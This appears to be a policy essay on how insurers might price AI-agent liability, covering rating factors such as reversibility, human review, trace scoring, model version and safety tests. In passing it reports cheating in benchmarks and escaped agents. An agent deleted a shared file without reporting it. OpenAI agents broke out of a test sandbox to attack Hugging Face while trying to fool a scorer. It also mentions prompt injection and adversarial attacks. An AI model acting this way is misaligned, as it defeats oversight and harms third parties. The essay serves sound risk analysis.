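A backup helps only if someone notices the problem and can act on it. In a survey by Monte Carlo, nearly a third of organizations said they could not disable or roll back a harmful agent within minutes, and 14 percent said they could not do it at all (APMdigest, *Monte Carlo introduces new agent observability capabilities*). Monte Carlo sells tools for monitoring agents, so it has an interest in the result. Still, an insurer shouldn't take a deployer's word that it can reverse an agent's actions. Regulators should allow reversibility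 as a rating factor if the rating plan defines the classes of action and the discount depends on a timed drill in which the deployer stops the agent and restores what the agent changed.

### Human review

A person who checks an agent's decision before it takes effect can prevent a loss, and insurers have begun to ask about such checks. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe questionnaires that cover staff training and "human-in-the-loop" protocols, which set out when a person must be involved. But a company can have such a protocol even if its reviewers catch few mistakes. Suppose a lender's agent makes 2,000 loan decisions a day, and two employees working eight hours each split the job of approving them. The lender can truthfully report that a person approves every loan, but the reviewers have only about 29 seconds for each decision.

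Faster agents make this worse. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script*, written after an incident involving an OpenAI system, argues that agents can change course far faster than people can intervene. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the insurance broker Lockton that autonomous transactions could lead to different underwriting and pricing as human safeguards become less effective. Deployers also have a commercial reason to review less. Phil Dawson of Armilla told The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) that the "whole intent" of advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight in decisions. So a discount for human review that is about right today may be too generous in two years, even if the deployer's written procedures stay the same.

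Trout and colleagues suggest asking for override rates, meaning how often reviewers reverse the agent. A low rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that the reviewers aren't reading. The deployer can find out which by planting known errors among the real cases and measuring what share the reviewers catch. Regulators should let insurers give a discount for human review only if the discount depends on that catch rate and reviewers can stop an action before it takes effect.

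### Pricing each job from its log

Permissions, reversibility and money at risk interact, so insurers need a way to combine them. Xu and colleagues do this one job at a time, using a unit they call an episode. An episode consists of a customer, a task and a trace, which is the log of tool calls and messages the agent produces during the task. They apply this unit only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent does too many different things to build up a comparable history.

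Each action in the trace gets a score. This is its irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of four other things: how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the job it happened, and how clearly the logs would tie a loss to it. An action that only reads data therefore scores zero. The trace's overall risk is 60 percent of the average score plus 40 percent of the average among its riskiest actions, so one dangerous step still counts in a long and otherwise safe job. An S-shaped curve converts this risk into *p*, the probability of a claim. The expected claim *L* is then:

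L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible, *C* the policy limit and *ρ* the share the customer keeps. The last term is the average amount above the deductible, up to the limit. The discount *v* reflects how well the logs would prove that the agent caused the loss. The premium is:

P = (1 + θ) × L + λ × CVaR₉₅

CVaR₉₅ is the average claim in the worst 5 percent of cases. The insurer chooses *θ*, a percentage added to the expected claim, and *λ*, which sets how much it charges for those worst cases.

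In one worked example, a coding agent fixes a date-handling bug and then converts a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The estimated probability of a claim is 5.9 percent before the conversion and 22.1 percent at the end. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, the worst-case average is about $18,327, and the premium is $12,324. No business would pay that much to insure a single job of this size, so the dollar amounts only illustrate the arithmetic. The log is more useful for identifying the risky step. A rule that pauses the agent when the probability would pass 15 percent stops it just before the conversion.

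Xu and colleagues compared pricing from traces with cruder methods by simulating 25,000 episodes from four types of customer. Average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 for customers whose agents mostly read to $250,000 for financial operations. When every customer of a product paid the same price, the price differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Pricing by customer and type of task did better, and pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. Under the single price, low-exposure customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000. As low-exposure customers left, the price rose towards the cost of insuring financial customers, much as it does after a regulator bans a valid rating factor.

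The study also used 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent runs, each with one of four customer profiles attached. Xu and colleagues tested prices on each profile after calibrating them on the other three. The error was 69 percent lower than with a single price for financial customers, of whom there were only 41, and at least 93 percent lower for the others.

Accurate prices did not reduce the losses. To reduce them, Xu and colleagues had the system intervene only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review. This affected 18.8 percent of the real episodes and reduced the worst-case average by 72 percent, to about $3,070. A blanket rule against dangerous tools intervened in 25.7 percent of them and left the worst-case average at $5,018. If this holds outside the study, insurers should give credit for well-chosen reviews, which can reduce the worst losses more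 than a larger number of routine ones.

The dollar results are weaker evidence than they seem because they use no insurer's claims. Written rules assigned each trace a loss, with amounts anchored to 31 public cases. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not confirm the amounts. On the real logs, the rules that set the "true" loss share inputs with the rules that set the price, so some of the agreement between them is built in. The simulation has a similar problem. It generates each agent's behaviour from its true failure probability plus a little noise, so the estimated probabilities rank the episodes almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.948.

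Real agents are much harder to rank. On 5,000 SWE-smith logs, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning that it rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A simpler model based only on which tools the agent used did slightly better, at 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Failing at a coding task is also different from causing an insurance claim. In customer-service tests, some agents failed because a policy rule stopped them from acting, so a log with little activity can be a bad sign in customer service but a good one in coding.

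The study prices each job using the log of that same job, but an insurer usually has to quote before the year begins. It would have to rely on earlier logs, and nobody yet knows how well those predict the next year's claims. Regulators should allow trace scores but require the insurer to disclose the rules, keep the relativity under a low cap, and compare the scores with claims by a set date. Insurers might do better to start with a list of the tools each agent uses, which ranked the coding runs about as well and is much easier to audit.

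### Revenue or usage as the exposure base

All these relativities multiply an exposure base, so a poor base distorts every premium. Trout and colleagues call company size and revenue "crude" proxies for how much a business uses AI. Suppose two retailers each have revenue of $50 million, but one's agent handles 40 times as many conversations. An insurer could collect the same total by charging $80 per thousand conversations or $1.64 per $1,000 of revenue. Each retailer would pay $82,000 under the revenue rate, whereas under the conversation rate the lighter user would pay $4,000 and the heavier user $160,000.

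| Invented example | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | 50,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Premium based on revenue | $82,000 | $82,000 |
| Premium based on usage | $4,000 | $160,000 |

If insurers charge by revenue, the light user pays about 20 times what its risk requires and will probably go without cover. Revenue does have the advantages that it appears in a company's accounts and that no business will cut its sales to save on insurance.

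An insurer that prices by volume of use must choose a unit to measure it. Tokens, the pieces of text that model providers usually bill for, are easy to count but a poor guide to harm. An agent that checks its work at length uses more tokens, so charging by the token would penalise checking. API calls, which are requests to the model, are also a poor measure, because a deployer can bundle several tasks into one call. Completed actions, such as payments sent or loans approved, are closest to what people sue over, and businesses already record them. Since nobody knows the year's total in advance, the insurer can charge a deposit and adjust the premium at the end of the year, as workers' compensation insurers do with payroll.

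Regulators should allow usage as the exposure base, preferably measured in completed actions. They should keep revenue as a fallback for small customers who cannot produce a reliable count of actions.

### Telemetry from model providers

Model providers already hold much of the usage data that insurers want. Trout and colleagues propose partnerships modelled on telematics in commercial car insurance, where a device in the vehicle records how people drive. A provider could report an agent's tool calls, whether the deployer has switched off content filters, how often the provider blocks its requests, and which model version it runs.

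A deployer's logs would be more reliable than a questionnaire, but sharing them with an insurer raises privacy problems. A lender's logs, for example, contain details of borrowers' finances, which the borrowers may never have agreed to share. Insurers need only monthly counts to charge by usage, and Trout and colleagues suggest anonymised totals for the content of outputs. Trade secrets are also at risk, because system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives its agent, can reveal how the deployer runs its business. Providers would also want to protect their own secrets if an investigator asked to examine a model's internal workings after an incident.

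Disputes over claims may be the hardest problem. After a loss, the provider would supply the evidence in a dispute where it may be at fault. The insurer could also use data it collected for pricing to refuse a claim, for instance because a filter was off for a week. Injured people's lawyers may ask for the same logs. Better records help people with valid claims, but deployers have a reason to share as little as possible because the records could be used against them. Records may be incomplete even when deployers are willing to share them, because a provider cannot see an agent that runs on a downloaded model on the deployer's own servers.

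Regulators should allow telemetry, subject to conditions. Insurers should collect counts, and collect conversations only when a claim requires them. The deployer should be able to see and correct this data, and the insurer should not use it to deny a claim unless the deployer lied. Deployers that refuse telemetry should be able to submit their own audited records instead.

### When the use changes during the year

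Insurers set an annual premium on the assumption that the agent will do the same job all year. Suppose the retailer in the first example, which pays $40,000, launches a credit card in July and its agent starts answering questions about repayments. If the lender's relativity of 2.5 applies to the second half of the year, the premium should be $70,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that telemetry could reveal such a change, as a growing share of the agent's outputs looks like financial advice rather than customer support.

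If the insurer refuses to pay because the retailer didn't report the change, an injured customer might get nothing. A better rule would require the deployer to report a short list of changes, such as a new type of task, a new permission or a higher payment limit. Cover would continue after such a change, and the insurer would adjust the premium from the date of the change, using relativities already in the rating plan.

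Cowbell intends to measure customers continuously. It has added three AI factors to the eight it already used, along with "AI Connectors" that collect telemetry from a customer's systems:

- AI Exposure looks at which AI systems the customer runs, how important their decisions are, how much human oversight they get, and whether people can reverse their outputs.
- AI Vulnerability, which Cowbell labels "autonomy", mostly measures reliability, such as how often a system makes things up and how well it resists manipulation.
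- AI Assurance covers governance, including documentation, access controls and testing.

Most of what Cowbell measures is relevant to loss, but its announcement gives no weights, relativities or loss data. If the three factors feed a single score, a lender might offset an agent's unlimited payment authority with better paperwork. Cowbell's AI policy is non-admitted, so states will generally have little power to make Cowbell justify the formula. Regulators should let an admitted insurer use a combined score only if it justifies each part separately. They should also limit how often a new score can change the premium, since a deployer cannot budget for a premium that changes with every software update.

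## Model identity and version

Two retailers can give their customer-service agents the same job, permissions and volume of work but run them on different models. One may use a leading lab's newest release and the other a cheaper model from last year. Charging the retailers different premiums makes sense if the two models lead to different losses and the insurer can measure the difference before both models are obsolete.

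### How far apart versions are

Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI models, began publishing its results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats by taking a shortcut that makes a task look finished. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

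| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

An insurer that rated by developer would put Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon in one class, although Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Neon. Within the Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, and Gray Swan dates the two models six days apart. Smaller differences between models are less reliable. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true cheating rate could be close to that of either GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon.

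These percentages are not claim rates. If an insurer used the ratio between the two Google models as a relativity, a retailer that pays $40,000 with Neon would pay $314,000 with 3.8 Flash, which nobody could justify. Gray Swan's scenarios give an agent a chance to cheat, and an agent that looks up delivery dates may rarely get one. The benchmark also counts trivial and ruinous shortcuts equally. Many shortcuts harm only the deployer, as the deleted file did, so a liability policy would not cover them.

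Models that cheat can harm outsiders too. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack that shopping agents are exposed to. That strength matters less for an agent that only edits a company's own code. Applying one relativity per version to every use would therefore be wrong for some customers, even if the tests were perfect. The next section discusses whether test results predict losses at all.

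Other testers have found cheating in nearly every model they examined. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found it in all its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1 percent. Insurers therefore have to judge how much each model cheats rather than whether it cheats, and that judgement varies with the test.

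### What car and cyber insurers have done

Car insurers have rated by make and model for decades. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which US insurers fund, publishes each model's losses on a scale where 100 is the average. For 2020 to 2022 models, owners of the Dodge Charger SRT Hellcat made theft claims more than 60 times as often as the average. Part of any such gap comes from who buys the car and where they park it. An AI model's claims record will also partly reflect how customers use it, so a model popular with lenders will look worse than one popular with retailers unless the insurer first adjusts for use.

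The Hyundai and Kia thefts are a closer parallel, because a software weakness drove up claims and a software update reduced them. Many of these cars lacked an electronic immobilizer, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. In the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on 26 percent of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 96 percent for other makes. The institute found that by 2021, theft claims for Hyundai and Kia models from 2015 to 2019 ran at 2.18 per 1,000 insured vehicle years, compared with 1.21 for other makes. Then videos showing how to steal the cars spread on social media, and thefts rose sharply. Progressive raised its rates for some models, and Progressive and State Farm stopped selling new policies on some of them in some cities.

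In February 2023 the manufacturers began offering a free software update. The institute later found that whole-vehicle theft claims were 53 percent lower for cars that had it. Vandalism claims were 61 percent higher, probably because thieves still broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start. An insurer that rated only by make and model would have overcharged owners who had installed the update. It would also have missed the original weakness for years, since the cars had it long before thieves learned to exploit it. A newly discovered way to manipulate an AI model could increase claims involving that model just as suddenly.

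Cyber insurers have claims data on specific products. The cyber insurer Coalition found in its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* that businesses with an internet-exposed Cisco ASA device, which provides a firewall and remote access, were nearly five times as likely to have a claim in 2023. Businesses with exposed Fortinet devices were twice as likely to have one. Because this data comes from real claims, it is much better evidence for pricing than a benchmark. It still doesn't prove that replacing the device would prevent the loss, because a business that leaves one exposed may be careless about security in general.

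Lemonade, a US insurer, already bases prices on whether an AI system is in control. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Lemonade charges Tesla owners about half the usual rate for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software. The company identifies those miles from data the car sends. The offer began in Arizona and Oregon and expanded to Colorado on the same terms, according to Recamara's *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*. Lemonade (2026) announced a launch in Missouri in September.

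The offer also depends on the car's hardware and software version. Lemonade at first required Tesla's Hardware 4 computer and firmware 2025.44.25.5 or newer, and existing customers could join only at renewal. In October, Lemonade (2026) added older cars that run V14 Lite, a separate version of the software.

Lemonade supports its 50 percent discount with Tesla's figures of 52 percent fewer crashes overall, 63 percent fewer away from highways and 14 percent fewer on highways. If highway crashes cost the same with and without the software, these figures support a discount of only about 14 percent for a driver who uses it only on highways, but that driver still gets 50 percent. Drivers may also switch the software on when conditions are easy, which would make it look safer than it is. According to Electrek, Tesla's own insurance business gives a discount of at most 10 percent, on certain coverages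 only, to drivers who use the software for at least half their driving. The two insurers have filed very different discounts for the same software, so at least one discount is probably far too high or too low.

Lemonade expects to cut rates further as Tesla improves the software. A regulator should ask what happens to the rate if an update makes driving worse.

### Why AI models are harder to class

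Unlike a car's make and model, the AI model a deployer uses can change without any action by the deployer. Providers often let customers request a model by a general name that always points to the latest release, and they retire old releases on their own schedule. Gray Swan lists five releases from OpenAI and Google between November 10 and 18, 2026. An annual policy may span several of these changes.

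Claims accumulate too slowly to match this pace. In the first example, a retailer had a 10 percent chance of a claim each year. Suppose a safer version reduces this to 8 percent. The insurer would need about 1,800 customer-years on each version before the difference was twice its standard error, a common minimum for treating a difference as real. If each version lasts four months, that means 5,400 customers on each, and many of their claims would arrive after the version had been replaced. The insurer could detect a version that doubled the chance of a claim after about 120 customer-years. Claims data might therefore reveal a much riskier version while it is still in use, but will rarely show which of two good versions is safer.

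Trout and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the pace of AI progress. They estimate that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they expect models built on past losses to lag behind that progress.

Deployers can also change how a version behaves through the instructions they give it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. This drop was larger than the one between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests, though the two tests are not directly comparable. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.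 The instructions also made four models cheat more, so an insurer cannot assume that a safeguard that works on one version will work on the next.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own examples, alters the model itself. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training models on examples of minor cheating raised their rate of successful cheating on tasks involving serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar to one another, and few deployers would deliberately train a model to cheat. But a lender might do something similar by accident if it trained its agent on the conversations that closed the most loans and some of those misled the borrower. Insurers shouldn't automatically apply the original model's relativity to a fine-tuned version.

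Many agents also route work among several models, sending easy steps to a cheap one and hard steps to a better one. Suppose the better model has a relativity of 0.9 and the cheap one 1.3. If the better model handles 90 percent of the steps, weighting by steps gives 0.94. But if the cheap model sends every payment, 0.94 is far too low. The insurer should weight by completed actions, which are also the best unit for measuring exposure. This would also stop a deployer from earning a discount by having the better model do extra harmless reading.

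These complications make version a poor substitute for knowing what the agent does. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, pricing by product alone produced large errors, which is consistent with this, but the result does not show how much version adds once the price already accounts for use.

### When the safest model is also the most popular

Discounts for safer versions encourage deployers to move to the same few models, which adds to accumulation risk. Security software has already shown this risk. Businesses installed CrowdStrike's product to reduce their own risk, and it probably did so on most days, but in July 2024 a faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers across many businesses at once.

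Xu and colleagues show why signing up more customers doesn't remove this danger. In their model, there is a probability *q* that a faulty update hits every customer in the same period. With enough customers, ordinary bad luck averages out, and the variance of the average claim approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (average claim with the fault − average claim without it)²

Suppose *q* is 1 percent and a fault adds $50,000 to each customer's expected claims. The standard deviation of the average claim per customer is then about $5,000, whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million.

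Charging for the capital held against a shared fault can cancel a safer model's discount. In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, 800 on a popular model and 200 on a less common one. The popular model is safer from day to day, with expected claims of $16,000 per retailer instead of $20,000. Each model has a 1 percent chance a year of a fault that costs an extra $50,000 per customer, so a fault would cost $40 million in the popular model and $10 million in the other. The insurer holds $40 million of capital for the larger event and pays investors 10 percent a year for it. If the two faults are unlikely to happen in the same year, that capital also covers the smaller one, so the insurer could charge its whole cost to users of the popular model. Each would pay $5,000 a year for the capital, which is more than the $4,000 difference in expected claims.

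| Invented example, cost per retailer | Popular model | Less common model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected claims | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of a shared fault | $500 | $500 |
| Cost of capital | $5,000 | $0 |
| Total before expenses and profit | $21,500 | $20,500 |

The popular model, which is safer, now costs $1,000 more to insure. If the insurer instead spread the same $4 million cost of capital equally over all 1,000 retailers, each would pay $4,000 of it, and the totals would be $20,500 for the popular model and $24,500 for the other. The risk is the same in both cases, so the accounting method determines which retailer pays more.

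There is a decent argument for a surcharge on users of the popular model. Each additional user makes the worst event larger, and a surcharge gives some of them a reason to choose another model. But the surcharge depends on who else the insurer covers. A competitor whose customers mostly use the less common model would surcharge that model instead. Deployers might also switch to a model that makes more ordinary mistakes, and the people harmed by those mistakes would not benefit from the switch.

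Switching may also spread the risk less than it appears to. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) showed that text strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies. Products with different names may also run on the same underlying model or cloud service.

Regulators should make insurers file the accumulation loading separately from the version relativity and explain how they divide it among customers. The default should be an equal loading for all AI customers, because an insurer can limit its exposure to one provider more directly with reinsurance or a cap on its total payout for a single event. Regulators should allow a surcharge for a particular provider only if the insurer shows that it cannot manage the concentration in these ways. They also need to add up exposure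 across insurers, since exposure to one provider could be modest for each insurer but large for the market as a whole.

### New entrants and open-weight models

A new lab has no claims record. If insurers charge more for every unknown model, established labs get an advantage that has little to do with safety. A lab whose model has 20 insured deployers would need 90 years to build up the 1,800 customer-years in the earlier example. Deployers pay the surcharge and can avoid it by choosing a better-known supplier, so the lab might never get the customers it needs to build a claims record. A new model should start at a relativity of 1.0 unless the insurer has specific evidence against it. A nervous insurer can offer a lower coverage limit until it knows more.

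An insurer that wants to charge more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should do so for particular models rather than the whole category. In Gray Swan's test, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, which was worse than most closed models. But two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the worst results, and at least one Gemini 4 model did worse than the best open-weight model. Four models are also too few to judge all open-weight models.

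An open-weight model has one advantage for rating. The deployer can keep the same version for as long as it likes, so the insurer knows what it is covering. But the deployer can also remove safeguards, and no provider can confirm from its own records which version is running. The developer can't push a fix to every copy when it discovers a fault, much as Hyundai and Kia depended on owners to get the update installed. These are differences in how deployers manage the model, and the insurer can ask directly who can change the model, how the deployer learns about faults, and how quickly it installs fixes.

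### Defining a class and deciding when to re-rate

A version class should be a group of releases that the insurer has evidence to treat alike for a given type of use, because a class for each release would be too small to measure and soon out of date. Three classes are probably enough for now: lower risk, standard and higher risk. The filing should identify each release by the provider's exact label, since a brand name such as "Gemini" covers very different models. It should also list fine-tuned models separately from the originals. For a hosted model, the insurer can check the label against the provider's bills or usage records.

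Regulators should allow version as a rating factor on these conditions, and should at first limit its relativities to a range such as 0.8 to 1.25. The retailer that pays $40,000 would pay between $32,000 and $50,000, depending on its model. That difference is enough to make a deployer compare models. If the insurer uses test results to assign the classes, it should not charge for the same results again elsewhere in the plan.

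Not every change of model should change the premium:

| Change during the policy year | Effect on the premium |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the model within the same class | None |
| The provider retires a model and its replacement is in another class | New relativity at renewal |
| The deployer switches to a model in another class | New relativity from the date of the switch |
| The deployer fine-tunes the model | Review at once; new relativity if the class changes |
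| The provider releases a fix for a serious fault | None if the deployer installs it by a set deadline; surcharge afterwards |

When a provider retires a model, it makes sense to wait until renewal to change the premium, because the deployer has no say in the retirement and has already budgeted for the year. The insurer takes on some extra risk for a few months, which it can allow for in the base rate. As with a change of use, cover should continue when the version changes.

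Insurers should record which version was running when each error happened and which was running when the claim arrived. Otherwise a deployer's premium could rise because of its old version's mistakes, even after it had switched to a safer one.

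## Safety evaluation results as a rating factor

Two retailers can run the same version of the same model and still have very different agents. One may have written careful instructions and added a filter that blocks refund promises, while the other did neither. An insurer could tell them apart by testing each agent as the retailer runs it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to base prices on such tests because insurers have so little claims history.

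### From a test score to a premium

A performance test runs an agent through realistic tasks and counts how often it fails. Red teaming means attacking the agent to find out how badly it can fail. The insurer then needs to calibrate the results by estimating how many failures it takes to produce one claim.

The retailer in the first example handles 500,000 conversations a year. With invented test results, the insurer could reach its price like this:

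1. A tester puts the agent through 10,000 simulated conversations. The agent gives seriously wrong information in 20 of them, a failure rate of 0.2 percent.
2. At that rate, the agent will make about 1,000 such errors a year.
3. Most customers won't notice the error or will settle for an apology. The insurer assumes that one error in 10,000 leads to a claim, which gives 0.1 claims a year.
4. A claim costs $200,000 on average, so the expected loss is $20,000.
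5. Adding 20 percent for uncertainty and accumulation, then dividing by 0.6 to cover expenses and profit, gives a premium of $40,000.

The tester measured the failure rate, but the insurer guessed the number of errors per claim. If that guess is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the right premium could be anywhere from $4,000 to $400,000:

| Errors per claim | Claims a year | Premium |
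|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $400,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | $40,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | $4,000 |

Sampling error in the test matters much less than uncertainty about errors per claim. With 20 failures in 10,000 conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.31 percent, which puts the premium between $24,000 and $62,000. Testing four times as many conversations would roughly halve that range, but the insurer would still be guessing the number of errors per claim.

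Red teaming helps insurers estimate how large a claim could be. If attackers can get the agent to reveal one customer's address, a claim may be small. If they can get the whole customer list, the insurer has to plan for a claim in the millions. Red teaming can't establish an upper limit on severity, although Trout and colleagues treat it as a way to find one. An attack that extracts 50 records shows only that the worst case is at least 50, since a better attacker might get more. An upper limit has to come from something no prompt can change, such as an account that can open only 50 records a day. Trout and colleagues make a similar point about defences against hidden instructions. A creative attacker can get past some filters, whereas a design called CaMeL separates the instructions an agent follows from the data it reads, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. They think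 premiums should reflect this difference.

### Comparing customers instead of predicting claims

The insurer can avoid much of the calibration problem by using the test only to set a relativity. Suppose a second retailer's agent fails in 0.1 percent of conversations. If errors lead to claims equally often at both retailers, the second will have half as many claims from errors, whether it takes 1,000 errors to produce a claim or 100,000. The insurer still has to set the base rate from whatever other evidence it has.

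Suppose two retailers deploy AI systems, and the second retailer's system has half the error rate of the first's in safety tests. The two systems' errors may not be equally dangerous, since a wrong delivery date and a wrong allergy warning each count as one failure. Tests also miss some causes of claims. If the tested kind of error causes 40 percent of claims, halving the error rate reduces total claims by only 20 percent, so the second retailer's relativity should be 0.8 rather than 0.5. An insurer that files a 50 percent discount is assuming that every claim comes from behaviour it has tested.

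### The case for test-based prices, and two objections

Trout and colleagues give two reasons to prefer tests to claims statistics. Tests measure a specific system, whereas industry averages don't show the difference between two agents that share a model but have different safeguards. Tests also evaluate the agent the deployer runs today, rather than the older ones behind past claims.

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objected in June 2026 that current evaluation methods were not built for underwriting. Most benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed tasks, while insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together. Scores also bunch near the top, so insurers can't use them to sort customers. *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) cites examples from Gallagher Re's report,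 including scores of about 95 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of advanced science questions and about 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a programming test.

This objection is strongest against public benchmarks of what models can do. To address it, Gallagher Re recommends testing with realistic inputs, attacking the system, and continuing to monitor it as models change (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Trout and colleagues propose something similar. Gallagher Re's point about shared failures is harder to answer, because testing one retailer's agent cannot show whether a thousand others would fail on the same day. To find out, an insurer would have to take the inputs that made one customer's agent fail and try them on its other customers' agents.

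Joerg Proeve raises a more basic objection in Insurance Thought Leadership. He has seen no public demonstration that a test signal correlates with more frequent losses, can be used to estimate their size, and remains reliable across a portfolio. He contrasts such signals with the weather station readings used in weather insurance, which both sides can check. An agent's rate of made-up answers depends on the test questions, the tester, the model version and the business using the agent. Trout and colleagues' pricing formula doesn't resolve his objection, because it doesn't specify how an insurer would predict claims from failed tests.

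### Whether scores predict failures in use

No published study appears to have compared AI evaluation scores with insurance claims. The closest study is about misbehaviour, which happens before any claim. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the same grader checked its real conversations for the same 20 kinds.

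The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84 percent of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts covers only banned content, such as sexual material. On those categories, the simulation was right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent, little better than chance. The simulation's forecasts of the actual rates were mostly within a factor of two to five. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search.

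These results are good for AI research but imprecise for pricing. If the failure rate were off by a factor of three, the retailer's $40,000 premium would become $13,000 or $120,000. The simulation also did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. An insurer might therefore do about as well by reusing last year's measured failure rate, unless the deployer has changed something important, which is when a new test is most useful.

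The study also excluded business traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which a deployer's own agent usually reaches a model. But a deployer could use the same method on its own logs by replaying recent conversations through the agent it wants to insure. This is harder when the agent uses tools, because a test could send real payments. In a separate experiment on coding work by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' responses. The simulated runs were realistic enough that another model, asked to pick out the real run, was right only about half the time.

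Off-the-shelf safety benchmarks look less promising. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared four benchmarks for agents, and the three with broad coverage ranked the same 18 models differently, so an insurer's choice of benchmark would decide which customers got a discount. On one of the four, a model that answered "unsafe" every time would outscore five of the 21 models with valid results. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared five other benchmarks, also concluded that a model's score depends on how the tester runs the test.

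Test results differ from behavior in use partly because many benchmarks are so simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 68 percent relied on a single exchange with the model, whereas a borrower may question a lender's agent for half an hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

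The definition of failure can also change how models rank. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 percent of its outputs, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1 percent. Gibberish will annoy a retailer's customers but give them few grounds to sue. An insurer should count only failures that could plausibly lead to a claim.

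### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures can rule out only relatively high failure rates. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 independent prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Claims are far rarer. The retailer expects one in every five million conversations, so by the same arithmetic a tester would need about 15 million conversations without a claim to rule out a higher rate. Insurers therefore have to count ordinary errors and guess how many lead to claims.

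Short tests are also poor at distinguishing between agents that rarely fail. If an insurer wants to know whether an agent fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23 percent, according to Kaur's calculation. That is very little evidence for halving a policyholder's relativity.

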